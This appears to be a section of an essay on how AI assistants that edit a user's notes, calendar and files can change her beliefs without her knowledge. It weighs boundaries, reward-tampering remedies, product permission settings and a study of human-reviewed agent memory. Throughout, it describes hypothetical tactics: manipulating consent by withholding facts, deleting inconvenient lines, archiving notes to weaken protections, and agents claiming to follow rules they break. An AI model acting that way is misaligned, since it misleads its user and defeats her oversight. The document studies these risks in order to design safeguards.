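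The assistant also has to judge what Ana has authorized, and its score depends on the answer. Deleting the line scores 0.9 if "Tidy up my notes" covers it and 0.4 if it doesn't, so training on these scores would favour broad readings of her instructions. The assistant could also manipulate her permission by asking, on a busy afternoon, whether it may remove "outdated complaints" without showing her the one about the contractor. It would be safer if something other than the assistant decided what she had authorized, and if her permission didn't count when the assistant had left out what she needed to know.

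A strict version of the penalty would also stop the assistant from telling her useful things. Suppose it learns that her train is cancelled. Telling her would change what she believes, and she hasn't asked about trains. She would obviously want to know, so it would be reasonable to treat accurate and relevant news as authorized by default. But that default might also let the assistant send her a glowing, accurate review of the contractor just before she judges the booking.

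### When the assistant learns from its own edits

Ana's assistant also reads her notes and calendar to find out what she wants, so its edits can change that evidence as well as her beliefs.

Suppose several organizers happen to move their Friday meetings with Ana to other days, and her assistant updates her calendar each time. A month later, the assistant finds that her Fridays are mostly empty, concludes that she likes to keep them free and starts declining Friday invitations. Her Fridays become emptier, and the evidence for this preference seems to get stronger. But Ana never had this preference and hasn't said or written anything to suggest it, so the assistant has mistaken the effects of its own work for her wishes.

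Ana's files can also contain instructions. Her note on how she likes things done might include "ask me before rehiring anyone who has overcharged us". If the assistant deleted that line while tidying, it would change its own instructions. Deleting "overcharged us in March" from the contractor's note could also stop it from asking her, because it would no longer have a record that the instruction applies to him. The same deletion could affect what Ana believes about the contractor.

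Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goal. He is mainly concerned with training, where a system that has partly learned a goal may have reason to resist further changes to it. Ana's note on how she likes things done is a minor, everyday goal update. If the assistant would score higher without her instruction about rehiring, it has an incentive to lose it in a merge, and its goal isn't corrigible in Hudson's sense. But losing the instruction by accident wouldn't make its goal incorrigible, because the assistant gained nothing from the loss.

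Researchers have studied a more general problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. Farquhar and colleagues show that several proposed solutions fit their framework. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues require that an agent's actions have no influence on how it learns its reward function. They propose basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent hadn't acted. Ana's assistant would then infer her wishes from the calendar as it would have been without the assistant's changes. In that calendar, the organizers would still have moved their meetings, but nobody would have declined Friday invitations for her.

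This would be harder for the contractor's note. If the merged version leads Ana to write "no problems with him before" in a new note, the assistant would have to do more than ignore its own edits. It would also have to work out what she would have written if the line had still been there.

Another proposal, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to learn a model of the person's preferences, freeze it and use it to score the agent from then on. The assistant could no longer gain by changing what Ana wants, but it also couldn't learn from her when she changed her mind. If the contractor apologized and refunded the money, she might be happy to hire him again, but the frozen model would still treat her as annoyed with him. Updating the model regularly would help, but would also let in any changes in her preferences that the assistant had caused since the last update.

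### Skin, trusted stores or degrees

Perhaps the designers could avoid some of this modelling by choosing a boundary around Ana and having the assistant ask before crossing it. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that theories of rational choice have mostly neglected the boundaries that living systems maintain. He uses the word for things that really separate a living system from its surroundings, rather than for arbitrary rules. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and the firewall around a computer network. He also mentions customs for crossing boundaries politely, such as asking before hugging one's boss.

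In a later part of the series, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch tries to make this precise. He describes a boundary between a system's inside and its environment. One part of the boundary takes in influences from the environment, like perception, and another part carries the system's actions outwards. If the environment affects the inside without going through perception, he calls that infiltration. He measures it by how much knowing the environment's state would help us predict the system's next internal state and actions, if we already knew the system's own current state.

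The simplest boundary to draw around Ana is her skin. Her eyes are then part of the boundary, and her notes are part of the environment. If the assistant deletes a line from her notes overnight, it doesn't infiltrate the boundary, because the change reaches her through her eyes when she reads the note in the morning. This boundary is easy to find, but it doesn't protect her from silent edits. The assistant would have to ask before drugging her but not before editing any of her files.

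If the boundary includes the stores Ana trusts, deleting the line changes something inside it without going through her perception, so the assistant would have to ask first. The requested calendar update also crosses the boundary, but Critch allows for welcome crossings. He imagines two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens through its own decision-making process, neither has violated the other's boundary. Ana's instruction to follow the organizer makes the calendar update welcome in much the same way.

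With this boundary, the designers can distinguish the deletion from the calendar update without predicting what Ana will believe in October. The boundary doesn't stop the one-sided message, which she takes in by reading it, so they would still need a rule about persuasion. They would also need to know which stores she trusts.

Critch's measure isn't enough to fully determine a person's boundary once an assistant has access to her files. By this measure, a notebook that only Ana writes in is fairly well separated from her environment, but nightly edits by the assistant make her calendar look less like part of her and more like part of her surroundings. An assistant that protected only the boundaries it could detect might therefore weaken a boundary by editing, and then stop asking permission. Designers should base the boundary partly on what Ana has reason to rely on, even if other people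 and systems already interfere with it.

A graded boundary would reflect how she relies on some stores more than others. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* supports a more complicated graded boundary. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of these variables learns nothing more about the inside of the system by looking outside it. The paper concludes that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes things in the environment.

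An assistant could apply a graded boundary by multiplying the penalty of 0.5 by a weight for how much Ana relies on each store. If the contractor's note has a weight of 0.8, the penalty for deleting the line is 0.4 and deletion scores 0.5, so the assistant keeps the line. If the weight is 0.5, deletion scores 0.65 and the assistant deletes it. With these numbers, the assistant keeps the line only if the weight is above 0.6, so a small error in estimating how much Ana relies on the note could change the decision.

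The assistant might also be able to lower the weight itself. It could move the note to the archive, wait until Ana no longer opened it and then delete the line with little penalty. To prevent this, the designers would have to fix the weights before the assistant acted. Farquhar and colleagues similarly require that the estimate of how the delicate thing would have developed not depend on the action being evaluated.

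For an assistant like Ana's, a boundary that includes all the stores she writes in seems better than either alternative. It protects some notes she has long forgotten, but the only drawback is that the assistant has to ask before changing them or work within instructions she has already given. A graded boundary describes her reliance more accurately, but a small error in a weight can leave an important line unprotected. The weights would be more useful for deciding which requests need her full attention.

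### Is pointing at a person still easier?

Identifying Ana is harder than it first seemed, because the assistant has to distinguish her judgement from the effects of its own actions. Facts about her body and her files don't fully settle how to do that. A frank warning, a flattering summary and a deleted line can all change her opinion of the contractor. To say which of these are acceptable, the designers need a view about how people should influence one another, which is a question about values.

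Still, this question is smaller than the one they were trying to avoid, because they don't have to decide how much an overcharge should count against good work or whether Ana should give people second chances. Ana can decide those things as they come up and tell the assistant which kinds of edit she minds.

Her ability to correct the assistant is a large part of the proposal's appeal, but it helps least with silent edits. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she likes early meetings, she will complain after the first one. But she may never complain if it wrongly assumes that it may drop lines from her notes, because she won't know what is missing. So the designers need to get the assistant's handling of silent edits roughly right before she starts using it.

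Harms could reply that people already understand this well enough. A decent human secretary knows not to delete a complaint from his employer's notes just before she judges the person he hired, and he doesn't need a theory of where her mind ends to know this. This supports Harms's claim that people can learn to act corrigibly without too much work, and an AI system might learn it from examples. But the secretary would probably be less sure whether he could put the cheerful notes first, or shorten "hesitant until his board meets" to "hesitant". An assistant makes many more small choices like these than a secretary does, and the examples may not show it what to do.

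Giving the assistant a list of Ana's values instead wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Even with a complete list, it would still learn most of the facts about her life from her notes and calendar, so its own edits could mislead it. And if Ana values being able to trust her own records, the list would have to include that, and the designers would have to explain to the assistant what counts as tampering.

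## How can an assistant edit without bypassing the user?

Designers can do a lot about silent edits before anyone has a full account of tampering. The assistant can ask first, tell Ana afterwards, label its own work, keep old versions and leave things where she put them. In late 2026, the makers of two widely used assistants relied heavily on asking first and on sorting actions by how risky they look.

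### What Claude and ChatGPT may change

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can do everything Ana's assistant did. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it can create, update and delete calendar events, edit documents, and move files or put them in the trash. It can also change files in any folder on her computer that a user connects to it. Scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers, so Claude can work on her calendar and online documents while her computer is off.

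ChatGPT has a similar reach. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Google Drive, Outlook, Gmail and Dropbox among the tools ChatGPT can write to. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that since 28 August users have been able to connect their personal and work Google accounts at the same time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users choose how often the assistant asks for permission. The table is based on Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

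| Assistant and setting | What it does in connected apps without asking |
|---|---|
| Claude, Manual | Only what the user has marked "Always allow" |
| Claude, Auto | Most actions, unless an automated check flags them as risky |
| Claude, Skip | Everything except tools the user has blocked or marked "Always ask" |
| ChatGPT, Always ask | Nothing, including reading |
| ChatGPT, Allow read actions | Reading |
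| ChatGPT, Allow low-risk actions | Reading and changes that look low-risk |
| ChatGPT, Allow all actions | Any supported action (OpenAI doesn't offer this as a standard account-wide setting) |

Anthropic is making Auto the default for individuals and small teams, while Manual remains the default on most Enterprise plans. In Auto mode, all three of Ana's edits could go through without the assistant asking her. Anthropic says the automated check looks for risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the assistant. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions, but cutting a line to shorten a note might not look risky at all.

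Claude does ask before it permanently deletes a file, whichever mode the user has chosen. This would protect Ana's folders from the worst accidents, but it wouldn't protect a single line within a note, such as "overcharged us in March". If Claude left that line out when merging her two notes on the contractor, it might then ask whether it could delete the leftover note. She would probably agree without having been asked about the line, since the merged note would seem to contain everything.

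OpenAI's list of actions that may need extra review is closer to Ana's case. It includes editing a file or record and anything that would be hard to undo. ChatGPT may then show a card describing the app and the proposed action, which the user can allow or refuse. The card's usefulness depends on its description. Ana would learn much less from "Update the note on the contractor" than from a card that includes the line she is about to lose.

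It can also be hard to find out afterwards what changed. When Claude edits a Google document, a card appears in the chat, but Anthropic describes it as a way to open the file, not as a list of changes. Users can review past runs of scheduled tasks on a separate page. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says whether app logs are available depends on the app, the product and the workspace. Enterprise customers get a record of every call to an app in OpenAI's compliance logs, so if Ana worked for a large company, her employer might have a better record of what happened to her notes than she did.

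To protect against losing files, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to back up important ones and avoid scheduling tasks that are hard to undo. Neither Cowork guide describes a general undo button. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including any data it modifies during scheduled tasks.

### Which safeguards would have helped Ana?

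Permission settings mostly control whether an edit happens, while other safeguards affect whether Ana can still trust, find and recover what she wrote.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Meeting moved to 4 pm | Line about overcharging dropped | Project folder archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview and approval | Prior endorsement | Ana accepts the new time herself | She can refuse, if the preview shows the missing line | She can reply that she still owes a report |
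| Notice afterwards | Endorsement before she next relies on the store | She learns why the time changed | She can put the line back, if she sees the notice | She learns where the folder went |
| Mark of authorship | Automatic endorsement of her own words | A label shows that the assistant entered the time | There is nothing left to label, unless the app marks the gap | Little help |
| Version history | Recovery of what she lost | Rarely needed | The line survives in an older version | She can reverse the move, if the app recorded it |
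| Stable location | Availability | No effect | Her original notes stay where she expects them | The problem doesn't arise |

With a preview, an edited entry can meet even the strictest version of Clark and Chalmers' conditions. If Ana sees that the organizer has moved the meeting and accepts the change, she has consciously endorsed "4 pm", and the entry is there because she endorsed it. On both the historical and the dispositional readings, she then believes that the meeting is at 4 pm.

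A preview of the finished text would be nearly useless for the merged note, though, because every remaining sentence is true. Programmers avoid this problem by comparing the old and new versions side by side, often with removed lines in red and added lines in green. Ana would see her complaint in red and could keep it.

A notice after the edit lets her object before she relies on the result, so it matters where she sees it. She might read a morning email about 40 changes and forget it long before she next needs the contractor. A short message in the note about him, where the complaint used to be, would reach her as she was deciding whether to haggle. Even that could still fail, since notices only partly protected people in the Waterloo experiments.

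If the assistant marks its edits, Ana can go on trusting her own sentences while she checks the assistant's. Without the marks, finding one bad edit gives her a reason to doubt the whole note. The marks would also stop her from mistaking its tag "difficult client" for her own opinion. The assistant could use them too, to leave out its own edits when it works out what she wants, so that it doesn't take a run of Fridays it emptied as her preference. But marks are easy to lose, and may not carry over when Ana copies a sentence into an email.

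Clark's recent work supports this sort of arrangement more than it supports keeping assistants away from people's notes. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly use non-biological resources. He thinks recognizing this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. But Ana can practise the "extended cognitive hygiene" he recommends only if she can tell which entries are new. An app could show the assistant's entries in grey until she has looked at them, then let her adopt each one with a click.

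Version history makes a loss reversible, and restoring the exact words also keeps the link between Ana's note and what she saw on the invoice in March. But she will only look for them if she knows something is missing. Restoring the line also can't undo what has happened in the meantime. If she has already hired the contractor and recommended him to a colleague, she will have to correct her own belief and then her colleague's.

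Each edit needs its own undo. If Ana can only restore everything to how it was last night, she gets her complaint back but loses the calendar correction and turns up an hour early on Thursday.

Keeping things in stable locations is the simplest safeguard, and probably the best one for the folder. If the assistant moves the folder and leaves a shortcut in its old place, Ana can still find it. But she also used the folder's position to remember that the project was unfinished, and a shortcut preserves this only if it still looks like an active project. The assistant would do better to leave the folder where it is and suggest archiving it. The same approach works for the merge, where the assistant could write a combined note and keep both originals, although Ana would then have three notes on the contractor after asking for less clutter.

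### When people help manage an AI agent's memory

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about combining these safeguards, using the memories that AI agents keep when they write software. These agents often save information, such as a rule that a shop's prices must be in whole cents, and apply it in later sessions. The study examined what happens when developers help manage these memories. Because the memories guide the agent, not the developer, the study doesn't test whether people's own notes stay trustworthy. But the developers had a problem like Ana's, because an AI system was writing to a store that affected their work.

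Zhang and colleagues first interviewed 12 developers. One of them opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Ten said they usually checked the memory only when a result was wrong, and all 12 wanted the agent to ask before writing to it.

The system that Zhang and colleagues then built, MemoSync, involves the developer at several points:

- Before a task, the agent proposes new memories, suggests useful ones from other projects and points out entries that conflict or seem out of date. It saves only the changes that the developer approves.
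- The developer sees which memories the agent plans to use and what for, and can change the selection.
- While the agent works, links in its replies show which memory it is following, and the developer can stop it.
- Afterwards, a separate run of the AI model checks whether the agent followed each memory, because an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it.

Developers can also see the history of each entry and restore old ones from an archive.

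In the main experiment, 132 people who had used AI coding tools built parts of two rental websites over four sessions totaling about two hours. A third of them used MemoSync. Another third had an agent that updated its memory automatically, and they could read a summary of that memory. The rest had a text file that both they and the agent could edit.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
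|---|---|---|---|
| How well the content of stored memories matched what people wanted | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| Score on the programming task | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| Times each person looked at the memory | 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Times each person approved or changed something in it | 25 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

People using MemoSync did far more checking but didn't report a greater workload, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the task took. The researchers attribute this to the system showing people the relevant entries, so that they didn't have to look for them.

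Access to a file does not ensure that it reflects the user's wishes. Participants with the shared file could read and edit every line, yet their file matched their wishes worst. Zhang and colleagues think these participants lost track of the file's contents as it grew.

The first row of the table calls for some caution. After each session, participants rated only the memories then in the store, so if the agent had dropped something they wanted to keep, that couldn't have lowered the score. This experiment, like the ones at Waterloo, therefore reveals little about deletions. The MemoSync group had also approved many of their entries, and may have been inclined to rate them as what they wanted.

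A similar problem affects the claim that MemoSync helped mainly because people knew more accurately what the agent remembered. The agent had stored every listed entry in full, so someone who blindly trusted it would have got a perfect score on the entries' contents, though not on which projects each entry applied to. Zhang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

The programming scores are more convincing because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the memory. But MemoSync was already ahead in the first session, and the experiment compared whole systems, so the better scores might come from people's oversight or from how the agent chose which memories to use.

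Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One gave the agent a task and left to write a paper. When he returned, the final check had shown that the agent ignored one of his memories. He said he would previously have missed this. A similar check for lost information might help Ana with her merged note, if it were run by something other than the assistant that wrote the note.

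### When people stop reading

During that week, some of the developers began to find the questions unnecessary. Two didn't want to confirm the agent's selection of memories for simple instructions. Another thought the system should save his stated preference for a style of variable name without asking. The developers were volunteers in a study of memory management, so ordinary users may well lose patience sooner.

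Suppose Ana's assistant makes 40 edits a night and she needs 15 seconds to judge each one. She would spend ten minutes every morning approving changes, and by the second week she would probably be clicking "Allow" without reading. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited what AI wrote for them, even though they had only a few paragraphs to check. If Ana approves an edit without reading it, she has permitted the change but hasn't endorsed its content.

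Anthropic seems to accept that constant checking is unrealistic. It tells Cowork users not to expect to validate every command, and to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. This advice is sensible for attacks, but it wouldn't help with the contractor's note. Ana had asked the assistant to tidy her notes, so she would expect it to open them, and the only unusual thing was a line missing from one of them.

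Logs have the same weakness. An edit recorded only in a log that Ana never opens is still silent. The log is useful to her once she suspects something. Before that, it is more useful to the company that built the assistant, which can show that the information was available.

The assistant could choose which edits to bring to Ana's attention, as MemoSync's agent does when it proposes changes. But Zhang and colleagues point out that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss problems the aids don't flag. If the assistant deleted the line about overcharging because it seemed minor, it might also consider the deletion too minor to mention.

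Zhang and colleagues want such systems to show what they left out and why, and to separate the agent's decisions from the person's, so that responsibility matches actual influence. By that standard, clicking "Allow" on her thirty-eighth approval card of the morning doesn't make Ana fully responsible for a deletion.

### Asking every time or once for a whole class

Alternatively, Ana can give standing permission for certain classes of edit, though choosing the classes is difficult. She loses the chance to endorse each entry, but this matters little when her rule determines the result, as "follow the organizer" does.

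Current products mostly define permissions by tool and apparent risk. If Ana chooses "Always allow" for the tool that updates calendar events, the assistant can follow the organizer's changes, but it can also move the trains she deliberately enters ten minutes early back to their scheduled times. The setting allows much more than she meant to permit. Claude's Auto mode normally doesn't run its automated check on tools with this setting unless the connector marks them as destructive.

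A better test of whether an edit needs her permission is what it does to things she wrote or arranged herself. An ordinary program can compare the old and new text and detect whether any of her words are missing, without judging whether they matter. It would catch the deletion of "overcharged us in March" even if the assistant thought the line was trivial. This check also does part of what the penalty on unauthorized changes to belief required, because something other than the assistant determines when to ask her.

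Under this rule, the assistant could add labelled entries and carry out specific instructions without asking. It would ask before making any other edit that removed or reworded Ana's text or moved her files, and if she never answered, it would leave the original as it was. Anthropic already allows something similar for scheduled tasks. A task that needs a tool the user has marked "Always ask" may wait for the user or finish without the tool.

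The comparison would also flag many harmless edits, such as corrected spellings. Ana could give standing permission for spelling and exact duplicates, which a program can check fairly reliably. For the rest, the assistant could wait to ask until she next opened the note. She can easily judge whether an old overcharge is worth keeping when she is about to hire the contractor, but not when it is one of 40 questions over breakfast. Some notes she isn't using would stay untidy for months.

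Some records may deserve a rule that no general permission can override. Claude Code, a version of Claude for programmers, lets users write rules that block particular tools in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks. Ana could use a similar rule to stop the assistant from changing her note on how she likes things done. In Cowork, by contrast, users can attach standing instructions to a folder, and Claude can currently update those instructions on its own during a session.

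Standing permissions also need occasional review, since Ana can't sensibly keep permitting edits she never sees. Once a month, the assistant could show her a few edits it made under each permission and ask whether she wants to narrow that permission. Something other than the assistant should pick the edits at random, so the assistant can't show her only its best work. She is more likely to read five edits carefully than a list of 1,200.

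A rule about missing words would not catch the summary "hesitant about price" at the top of a client's note, because Ana's own sentences would all remain. A label would show her who wrote the summary, but she might still stop reading after the second line. The assistant could put summaries below her text, or show them only when she asked. Either way, they would save her less time, but she would read her own account of the client first.
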